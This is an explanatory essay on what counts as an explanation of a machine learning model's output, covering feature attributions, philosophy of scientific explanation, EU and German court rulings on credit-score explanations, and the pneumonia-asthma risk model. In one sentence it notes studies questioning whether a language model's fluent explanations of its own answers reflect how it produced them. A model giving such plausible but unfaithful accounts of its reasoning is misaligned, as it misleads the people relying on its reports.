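# What Counts as a Satisfactory Explanation of a Machine Learning Model's Output

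## What people ask for when they ask why a model gave an output

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, rather than having a programmer write it. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and biologists use them to pick out molecules worth testing. Since nobody wrote the rule, people who receive an output often cannot find out why the model produced it, and sometimes the people who built the model cannot either. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to supply these reasons. Its researchers have developed many methods but have not agreed on a definition of an explanation.

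The question "why?" can mean several things. Suppose a model that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) returns "cancer, 0.87" for one woman's scan, and she asks her doctor why.

### Four answers to one question

The doctor could reply that the model put the probability of cancer at 0.87 and that the clinic recalls everyone above 0.5. This is a *reported score*, the number a model outputs, given as the reason for a decision. Together with the clinic's threshold, it explains why the patient was recalled, but not why the model output 0.87.

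Or the doctor could show her the scan with a bright patch over the part of the breast where the pixels raised the number. This is a *feature attribution*. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the properties researchers want explanations to have, defines it as a list with one score for each entry in the input. Each score measures how much that entry contributed to one output.

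An engineer could go further by *retracing* the computation, which means following the steps by which the system computed its output from its input. Here, the engineer would write down the value of every pixel, then every multiplication and addition up to the final result, 0.87. For a modern image model, this would take many millions of lines.

The remaining answer is a *domain-level causal account*, an explanation in terms of causes in the world the model is about. It would be true even if no computer had processed the scan. In this case, cells lining one of the milk ducts have been dividing without control. Some have died, and calcium has collected where they were. Calcium absorbs X-rays, so it appears as white specks in the image.

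The score, the attribution and the retracing concern the model, while the story about ducts and calcium concerns the patient, and an answer can be true of one and false of the other. Suppose the hospital that supplied the training scans had examined its sickest patients on an older machine that leaves a faint mark in the corner of each image, and the model came to rely on that mark. The mark is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the thing to be detected. The statement "the corner pixels raised the score" is then true of the model but gives no information about the woman's breast. If she does have cancer, the story about ducts and calcium is correct about her but wrong about how the model arrived at 0.87.

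*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, states the default: XAI "'explains' the model, not the world". It describes several confusions, including that of a researcher who correctly identifies what drives a model and then presents it as what drives the disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical review of attribution methods, collects misreadings from published applied papers. Some make this mistake by claiming that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Others claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, which may be wrong even about the model. For example, suppose a model's score is twice the width of a lump in millimetres, and contributions are measured from an average width of 5. A lump of 8 millimetres gets an attribution of 2 × (8 − 5) = 6, but one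 more millimetre adds only 2 to the score.

Attributions can be interpreted as causes in the world only under narrow conditions. The same review describes work by Janzing and colleagues, who showed that certain attributions allow a causal reading if the model closely approximates the true average outcome for people with given features and the user has correctly specified what causes what. Specifying this requires knowledge of the disease, which no attribution method provides.

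The explanation a person wants depends a good deal on what they plan to do with it. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts requests for explanation by what the asker hopes to change. A developer wants to find and repair a fault inside the model, while a regulator wants to know whether anyone should be using the model in that setting. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on an entry should change the decision. The scientist, who is searching a model of protein interactions for new leads, can weed out false entries, but an omission may hide a discovery.

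### Where the number comes from

Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* gives the textbook description of training. Someone collects pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a scan and y is its label, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". The aim is to find a function f that takes any x to a y and makes few errors on the pairs. An optimisation procedure starts with some version of f, measures its error, slightly adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce the error, and repeats these last two steps many times.

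In a neural network the adjustable numbers are mostly *weights*. The network consists of layers of nodes, and each node computes something of the form

h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the numbers coming in, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training also sets, and g is a simple non-linear function. A common choice of g replaces negative numbers with zero. The results feed the next layer. At no point does anyone tell the network what a speck of calcium is.

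*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses as its running example an 18-layer network that researchers in Massachusetts built to grade breast density, a risk factor for cancer. They used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, including 41,479 images for training and 8,977 for testing. On the test images, the network matched the expert assessment 77% of the time across four grades of density, and 87% of the time when classifying tissue only as dense or not dense. In the clinic the figures were 90% and 94%.

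Anyone who has the file can print out the weights of such a network, but they are hard to interpret because g is nonlinear. In a purely linear system, each input has a fixed effect regardless of the other inputs. Suppose instead that a single node outputs x₁ + x₂ − 10, or zero if that is negative, and that x₁ is 5. If x₂ is 0, raising x₁ by one doesn't change the output, but if x₂ is 8, it raises the output by one. The effect of an input therefore depends on the other inputs. Each layer compounds this dependence, and no weight in the middle of the network stands for "speck" or "duct".

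This is why people ask for *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained. Many of them replace the network f with a simpler stand-in M, such as a small decision tree, so that M(x) is close to f(x). The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that such a stand-in must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, one could use it instead of the model. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model computed, and its *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. The two can differ greatly. A language model asked to explain its own answer will produce fluent reasons, but *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) notes that several studies have questioned whether those reasons reflect the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is also in tension with brevity, since a short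 explanation of a complicated function has to leave things out.

### Going together, changing, and what would have been

Judging a domain-level causal account requires a few distinctions from statistics. People with yellow-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others do. This is an *association*, which means that two things tend to occur together. An association between X and Y may arise because X causes Y, because Y causes X, or because something else causes both. In this case, smoking causes both. A factor that creates an association between two others by influencing both, without either causing the other, is a *confounder*.

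In an *intervention*, an investigator changes one factor from outside and observes what follows. For example, getting people to stop smoking would lower the cancer rate, but scrubbing the tobacco stains off their fingers would not. The randomised experiment is the standard example, because assigning the treatment by chance breaks its link to any confounder. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened had things been different, such as whether a particular patient who smoked would have stayed healthy if she had never smoked. Nobody can observe that directly, so it has to be inferred from a theory or a causal model. Some XAI methods use this form to give *counterfactual explanations*, which state how an input would have had to differ for the model's output to differ.

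A model trained to predict lung cancer could make good use of stained fingers. Its feature attributions would then give the stains a high score, which would accurately describe the model. The stains are "predictive" but not "causal" as *FADO* (2026), a method for estimating causal effects from tables of data, defines those terms: a feature is predictive if it has a high attribution in a prediction model, and causal if intervening on it would change the outcome.

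### What philosophers have counted as an explanation

People who write about XAI now draw on a long debate among philosophers of science about what an explanation is. The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948. On their *deductive-nomological* account, an explanation is a valid argument from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a heated gas. All gases expand when heated at constant pressure; this gas was heated at constant pressure, so it expanded. On this view, the argument explains the event by showing that it was to be expected.

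Hempel later extended the idea to laws that yield only probabilities. Suppose a man with a streptococcal infection takes penicillin and recovers. On this *inductive-statistical* account, the penicillin explains his recovery because most people who take it for that infection recover, which made his recovery likely. If fewer than half of them recovered, the same facts would not explain it.

Two counterexamples did lasting damage to the deductive account. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. It is also true that men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant, so one can deduce that John Jones, who takes them, will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Both examples apply almost unchanged to prediction models. A program could calculate flagpole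 heights from shadows with perfect accuracy, and we could retrace its arithmetic exactly, without learning why a pole is as tall as it is.

Wesley Salmon concluded that explanations have to cite causes. On his *causal-mechanical* account, from 1984, an explanation describes the processes that carry a structure or a mark continuously through space and time, and the interactions in which such processes meet and alter one another. In noise cancellation, for example, two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, meet and interfere. The *new mechanists*, whose work became prominent around 2000, had biology in mind. They held that an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism and what each part does, from start to finish and without gaps. An explanation of how a cell makes a protein begins with messenger RNA binding to a ribosome and ends with the release of the finished molecule. A randomised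 trial can establish that a drug works without meeting this demanding standard, because the trial can leave open the drug's *mechanism of action*, the biological process through which the drug has its effect.

James Woodward's account is the one XAI researchers borrow from most readily. On the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An explanation then has to answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Consider a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the field around it is

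E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Deriving this from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, explains the field, because the same derivation yields what the field would be with twice the charge, or at half the distance, or if someone bent the wire into a loop. The colour of the wire does not come into it, since repainting the wire changes nothing. John Jones's pills drop out for the same reason.

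### Whether a network is already explainable

Philosophers worked out these accounts for gases, infections and cells. Erasmus and colleagues argue that they apply to neural networks without special adjustment, and that networks are therefore already explainable. Their reason is that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complex. For example, if an event follows deductively from a law and some facts, it also follows from those facts and twenty more detailed laws that jointly entail the original one. The longer deduction is harder to understand, but the definition of a deductive explanation doesn't limit the number of premises. They make the same argument for the statistical, causal-mechanical and mechanistic accounts.

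For the breast-density network, the deductive version lists every weight and connection, the pixel values of one image, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class, then deduces the grade. This is retracing in the form of an argument from laws. Their statistical version instead explains why the network is usually right, citing the training procedure and the data. The mechanistic version treats nodes and layers as the parts and signalling as what they do. They say complexity damages *understanding*, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation, so an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist cannot. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that somebody finds easier to understand, and they count popular attribution methods as interpretations.

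They leave Woodward out because they see his demand that explanations be "deeper or more satisfying" as a matter of quality. The omission is odd, because his what-if questions naturally suit a system whose inputs anyone can vary.

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, a rule that requires only "an explanation" demands almost nothing, because a company could comply by handing over a file of the model's weights. A useful rule would have to specify who should understand the explanation.

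In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya objected that they had overlooked an account of explanation in which complexity matters. On this account, from Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws do for planets, projectiles and tides. The breast-density network instead uses an enormous number of premises to draw conclusions about one kind of image. In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) answered that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations", and added that many networks share techniques such as the standard training procedure, which is unification of a sort. Both sides agreed that "in what sense are AI systems explainable?" is a better question than whether they are.

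In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the claim that networks are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means a true account that somebody could write down. His best argument concerns laws, which Hempel required to be general. Hempel expressly excluded any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and a description of a trained network looks very much like such a list (this weight is 0.3, that one is −1.2). The function the weights define is still a fact about one artefact built for one job, even though, as a defender could reply, it covers every image anyone might feed in. Páez is also persuasive on the statistical account. Saying that a reliable cat detector usually recognises cats adds nothing to knowing that it is reliable, and doesn't explain how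 it dealt with a particular picture. He also holds that the numbers passing between nodes are not physical marks of the kind Salmon meant, so talk of causal processes in a network is only analogy.

Páez also argues, less convincingly, that nobody can verify which setting of the weights produced a given output, because many different settings fit the training data equally well. But that limits only what one can work out from the data, and an engineer with the weights file can read the setting directly. The argument does hold for a patient, a court or a rival firm that can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

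Páez wants to replace explanation with understanding, judged by success in use. A person understands a model if she can predict what it will do, repair it or game it. A simplified model can support this understanding even if its details are false, as long as it is true enough for the purpose. Judging understanding by use makes claims about XAI testable, and the results so far are discouraging. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez cites, participants tried to identify the decisive factor behind a system's advice and to predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual examples alone helped with neither task. Rules helped people find the factor but did not help them predict. On Páez's view, an explanation method has to succeed in trials like this with the people who will rely on it. The drawback is that an explanation can pass such trials and still be false about a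 particular person's case.

### Models as mathematics

Buijsman also denies that explanations of models are causal, but for the different reason that a model is a mathematical object. When the same network runs on two computers, there are two physical processes but only one model. If a chip fails and the computer prints the wrong grade, the computer has malfunctioned, but the model has not changed. Strictly speaking, then, the causes are in the machines that run the model, not in the model itself.

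This matters less than one might expect, because Woodward's what-if questions still have answers. If the pixels had been different, the output would have been different, and one can check this by running the program again. What-if questions about training have answers too. Face recognition systems were much less accurate on people with darker skin. Developers traced the gap to data sets made up mainly of lighter faces, and more representative data reduced it considerably. The makeup of the data explains the gap because changing the data changes the gap.

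The flagpole problem also arises here, because equations can be solved in either direction. Someone who knows enough about how a model was trained can often recover training data from it, yet the data explain the model and not the other way round. Buijsman bases the direction of explanation on the order of execution, since the data must exist before training starts and the input before the output. He concedes that this does not cover every case. A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that if more women than men carry a disease, any test estimating a person's risk must be skewed in at least one of three ways, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction. The theorem explains why engineers keep running into the same trade-off between kinds of fairness, but it describes no sequence of events, so the direction of that explanation must have some other basis.

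Some people who study networks don't accept the ban on causes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which concerns research into the internal workings of networks, requires explanations to trace a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. The disagreement may matter little in the laboratory, since both sides can change a value inside the network and see what happens to the output. It matters more in the clinic. If the dependence of 0.87 on a patch of pixels is a fact about a function, studying the function can't establish what is growing in the woman's breast, and her doctor needs a biopsy to find out.

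## A refused phone contract: a credit score and the explanation a court required

A doctor who doubts a model's output of 0.87 can check it with a biopsy, but a phone company that refuses a customer a contract never learns whether she would have paid her bills. She cannot prove that she would have, but she can ask how the company reached its decision. Courts in the European Union (EU) have been working out what the answer must contain.

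The leading case concerns a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused it to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the reason for the refusal.

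In 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had broken data protection law by failing to explain the score, or at least to justify not explaining it. The agency claimed a trade secret and gave no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what a sufficient explanation would be. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

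### What the Court of Justice asked for

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, the person can generally give her view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Reading the two articles together, the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because a person cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

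An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to disclose much more: the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value (for example, all ages from 30 to 39). The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

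The agency could not use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Even a complete retracing of the calculation is therefore not an adequate answer to CK. Erasmus and colleagues would call the full calculation an explanation that she does not understand, but the law entitles her to one she can understand.

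The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation behind the refusal. A leaflet on how credit scoring works in general would not meet this requirement, nor would an account of a different calculation. If the profile the operator acted on differed from the score CK received, the agency had to explain the difference.

The Court did not give CK the means to check what the agency told her. The Viennese judges had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to tell whether the decision was based on it, since otherwise an agency could send her any explanation, true or not. The Court replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check her personal data. That does not let her check the explanation, because an agency can have her date of birth right and still misdescribe how it used it.

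The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case. Unlike the customer, a judge who has the formula can compare it with the explanation.

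The trade news site PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case in which a credit agency claimed that material was secret but did not submit it to the court, despite repeated requests. The agency had also said that it held no specific scoring data on the complainant, but it emerged during the proceedings that it had sent companies scores for the complainant in 2016 and 2018. Those scores indicated "very good creditworthiness".

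### What a score conveys

CK had a score from the start, but it did not help her. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* explains what such a score meant in another Austrian case. A customer applied to an energy supplier that received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month, and was rejected within minutes. The credit agency KSV1870 had calculated a "RiskIndicator" of 403, which stood for a 3.53% probability of payment default within 12 months.

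A score of 403 is meaningful only with its scale, which converts it into a probability that can be checked. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens. For example, among 10,000 people given a 3.53% probability of default, about 353 should default. An agency can test this against its records, although they contain less information about people whom companies refused, since those people never had the chance to pay or default.

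Calibration is a reason to trust a score as a frequency, but it doesn't explain why an applicant got that score. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants will default. A model that gives every applicant 10% is perfectly calibrated. Another model sorts them by how long they have lived at their address. Of the 500 who moved recently, 80 will default, and of the other 500, 20 will. This model gives 16% to the recent movers and 4% to the rest, so it is also perfectly calibrated. A woman who has just moved gets 10% from one model and 16% from the other. If the lender refuses everyone above 12%, whether it refuses her depends on which model it bought. To explain a refusal, someone would have to tell her that the model sorts people by time at address and that the lender's cutoff is 12%, because the score alone doesn't show either fact.

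The number doesn't explain the applicant's finances any better. People default because they lose a job, fall ill, separate from a partner or forget to pay, and a domain-level causal account of a default would include such causes. If the energy customer had received the contract and then defaulted, the figure of 3.53% would not have explained why. Hempel's statistical account would rule it out as an explanation, because the score made default very unlikely.

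### How far different data would have changed the result

The Court of Justice suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed for automated decisions under the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what would have to change to get a better one.

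Their method is a search. Let f be the model, x the applicant's data and y′ the output she wanted. The search looks for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is large when the model's output for the altered data is far from the wanted output, y′. d(x, x′) measures how far the altered data are from her real data, and the search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result is the set of data closest to hers that would have brought success. The applicant doesn't need to see the formula, and anyone who can run the model can confirm the statement by entering the altered data.

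A small invented lender makes this concrete. It calculates

score = 40 + 5 × (years at current address) − 15 × (unpaid bills)

and accepts anyone with 60 or more. An applicant with 5 years at her address and 1 unpaid bill scores 40 + 25 − 15 = 50, so the lender refuses her. With no unpaid bills she would have scored 65. With 7 years at her address and the same unpaid bill, she would have scored exactly 60. Both of these are true explanations of the refusal:

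- If you had had no unpaid bills, we would have accepted you.
- If you had lived at your address for 7 years, we would have accepted you.

Learning about the bill is more useful to her than learning about her years at the address, because she can do more about it. She can look it up and, if it belongs to a previous tenant, have the record corrected. If it is hers, she may be able to pay it. The only thing she can do about her time at the address is wait two more years.

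The search does not take this into account. To compare years with bills, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. If time at address typically varies by 4 years and unpaid bills by 1, two more years count as a change of 2/4 = 0.5 and one bill fewer as a change of 1, so the search returns the years because that change is smaller. In a city where time at address typically varies by only 1 year, the two years count as 2, and the search returns the bill. The same applicant with the same score then gets a different explanation because other people in the data move more often. A lender can avoid this by offering several counterfactuals, though this makes the answer longer.

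A more basic objection is that a person may not be able to make the change in life that was made to the model's input. The lender's file may count any bill that went unpaid in the past three years, in which case paying it now alters nothing. Changes in life also tend to bring other changes with them. Suppose the applicant moves somewhere cheaper to free up money, and pays the bill. Her unpaid bills fall to 0, but so do her years at the address, and she now scores 40, which is worse than before. The statement about the bill was true of the model with everything else held fixed, but her move changed another input. Predicting what would happen to all her inputs requires knowledge of how they affect one another, which the model does not contain.

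The objection is more serious for some uses of counterfactual explanations than for others. An applicant contesting a past decision wants to know what the lender would have done with correct data, so a change of input is the right thing to consider. Counterfactual explanations are much less reliable as advice on what to do next. The lender may also have replaced its formula by the time the applicant has followed the advice.

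A counterfactual can mislead by omission, too. Suppose the lender also takes off 10 points for certain postcodes, and the applicant lives in one of them and still ends up with 50. The sentence about the bill remains true, so the lender can send it to her without mentioning the postcode, even though she would probably find the postcode more interesting.

### German courts and the SCHUFA scores

German courts have since examined what a credit agency must include in its answer. In 2018 a woman applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank, and SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank classified this as "significantly increased to high risk" and declined the loan, although the score looks good to a layperson and SCHUFA had no negative entries about her payments.

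Her complaint had already led the Court of Justice to rule in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided the rest of her case. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA has to identify the data it used, say why those kinds of data predict payment, and state whether her neighbourhood played a part. It must rank the factors by their influence on her score and explain how changes in individual data would alter it. It must also explain why 85.96% counts as high risk. Part of the reason is that TeamBank had a scoring model built for a loan product that attracts riskier borrowers, but this doesn't explain why this borrower scored badly.

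SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret, but general information is not enough. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, stresses that the explanation has to be individual. The required answer combines a counterfactual explanation with something close to a feature attribution. SCHUFA must also answer the question about the neighbourhood, so it cannot make the same omission as my invented lender.

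The Wiesbaden court also asked what SCHUFA could still have to hide after announcing a new score in April 2025. The new score replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve, each with published points, so that people can work out their own result. Retracing the calculation is a suitable way to explain such a score because a person can add up the points on paper.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, took up the subject on 21 October 2026. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) describes the case of a man who had received a letter from SCHUFA listing his probability of meeting his obligations. The figures ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% on enquiries from the same bank, with no explanation of why they differed. The letter also rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history, between "++" and "--".

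The judges found such a letter inadequate when a decision has been automated. SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind its ratings and how it weights the types of data, and it has to address obvious puzzles such as the widely differing scores. In 2014, by contrast, the same court treated the weights as a trade secret under the older German law, as Blasek (2025) notes in slides on the subject.

SCHUFA nevertheless won the appeal for the time being. The court sent the man's case and three others back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. One reason was that the Dresden judges had ordered SCHUFA to give the weights of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", a phrase the higher court found too vague. The invented lender's formula shows two ways to read it. An unpaid bill moves the score by 15 points and a year at the address by only 5, so bills have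 more influence per unit. But the refused applicant's five years added 25 points and her one bill took away 15, so the years had more influence on her score. An order to rank factors by influence, like the one from Wiesbaden, needs to specify which measure to use.

The court also held that the GDPR gives people no right to be told how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A person can therefore demand an explanation of how SCHUFA arrived at her 85.96%, but not evidence that about 86 in 100 people with that score pay.

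### Who has to show that the score mattered

The right to an explanation depends on a decision, and a bank or shop usually makes the final one, rather than the credit agency. The customer rarely knows how. On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on a case in which a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court had ordered the agency to explain the score, reasoning that such scores are a decisive factor in how companies treat customers. The higher court set the order aside because the lower court should have established that a particular decision about the man had relied on the score, not just that the score might have harmed him.

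The German judges also require a real decision, but they make it easier to prove. Pfitzer explains that the customer needs to show that the agency sent a score to a company and that the company decided against him at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and the agency has to cast doubt on that. Without this presumption, the right would be nearly worthless, because the customer, the agency and the company each hold only part of the information.

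On the same day in June, the Austrian court decided another case, about the statistics that go into a score. A man argued that these were his personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. According to PPC Land, the court held that the score is personal data, but that a general statistic, which may be the same for many people, does not become one man's data just because an agency used it to calculate his score. Yet a customer cannot work out why he got his score without knowing the default rates the agency attaches to his age and district, even if he knows everything it holds about him. The court expressly left open whether an agency must disclose such figures as part of the "logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h).

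### The right to explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a company or authority bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud.

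CK would have addressed this demand to the phone operator, since Article 86 binds whoever uses the system. The article also applies when a human makes the final decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally does not. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to AI systems as the Act defines them. A points table that people wrote entirely by hand would probably not count as an AI system.

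The date from which people can use Article 86 is unclear. The original date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But a lender can argue that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for that class take effect, which would delay the right until December 2027 as well. Until this is settled, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

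### Whether automated systems can give what the right is for

The philosopher Elanor Taylor doubts that rights of this kind can do what they are meant to do. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, she argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from an automated system. She recommends judging automated decision-making by its outcomes instead.

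A clerk who refuses a loan has reasons, meaning considerations she took to count against lending, and the applicant can argue that they were bad ones. The formula with the postcodes has no reasons in this sense. One can report that the postcode lowered the score by 10 points, and even that people from that postcode defaulted more often in the past, but no amount of detail about the calculation will answer the applicant's question of why it was right to hold this against *her*.

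One reply is that the people who made the formula have reasons. Somebody decided to use postcodes, and somebody set the threshold at 60. The Wiesbaden court's demand that SCHUFA say why each kind of data predicts payment is addressed to them. This reply works well for a table of twelve criteria, but less well for a model that learned thousands of weights from data, where the only reason anyone can offer for a particular weight is that it improved the predictions.

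The other reply is that the right has a more modest purpose than Taylor supposes. The Court of Justice tied the right to contesting the decision, which CK can do without a moral justification from a machine. If she learns that a different address would have got her the contract, and the address on file is wrong, she has what she needs to contest the refusal. Judging the system by its outcomes would not have helped her, since an agency can be right about nearly everyone and still have the wrong address for CK.

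Taylor's proposal is better for judging whether the rule itself is fair. An applicant who knows exactly how her postcode affected her score still cannot tell whether the lender turns away thousands of reliable payers from her district. To find out, a regulator would have to compare scores with payment records across the whole population and find a way to estimate how the people the lender refused would have paid.

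## A pneumonia risk model and asthma: what feature attributions say and do not say

Lenders rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid their loans. Similarly, hospital records show how patients fared in hospital but not how they would have fared at home. In the 1990s, several models trained on such records learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

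The models came from a University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University project on the cost of health care. American hospitals admitted more than 900,000 people with pneumonia in 1987. The project's doctors wanted to find as many patients as possible whom they could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and usually more comfortable. A model that estimated each patient's risk of dying would help them choose those patients.

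### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each patient's record included 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether they had asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Others included a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules.

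The aim was to identify survivors, so the team counted how many of each model's predicted survivors had died. When the models classified about 30% of patients as survivors, fewer than 1.5% of those patients had died. The models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules labels patients low-risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen pressure is above a certain level. The doctors wanted about 99% of the patients labelled low-risk to survive. The researchers achieved this by weighting a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as an unnecessary "high risk" label. Of the 1,521 test patients that the resulting rules labelled low-risk, 15 had died.

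Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the program learned the rule "HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)" from one of the project's pneumonia datasets. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, yet the pattern in the data was real. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

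The researchers decided against using their neural networks on patients, even though these were the most accurate models. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. The researchers could have repaired that, for example by removing the asthma input, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get unusually intensive care, and a network could then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it.

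The resulting loss of accuracy depended on the data. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a large difference, but on the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02.

### A model that doctors can read

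Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that is both accurate and readable. A *generalised additive model* has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆),

where the log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, and each f is a curve that training fits to one input. Their version also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

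Anyone can draw the curves and read them. The constant β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Age contributes −0.27 for patients under 50 and +0.35 at 86. If all the other terms are zero, the predicted risk is about 8% for a patient under 50 and 14% for an 86-year-old.

The graph for asthma showed a negative contribution, so the new model had learned the old pattern. A doctor can delete the term or redraw it above zero, although she can't determine from these data how far above. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two similar patterns that the earlier project had missed. The graph for heart rate looked strange because the database had recorded every normal value as zero, which left no heart rates between 40 and 120 in the data.

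In such a model, the feature attributions are the calculation itself, so they are perfectly faithful. But people can read them only when there are few. The same researchers built a second model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six largest contributions for each patient. One patient had a 93% predicted risk, and the top four contributions all came from counts of earlier hospital stays.

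### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

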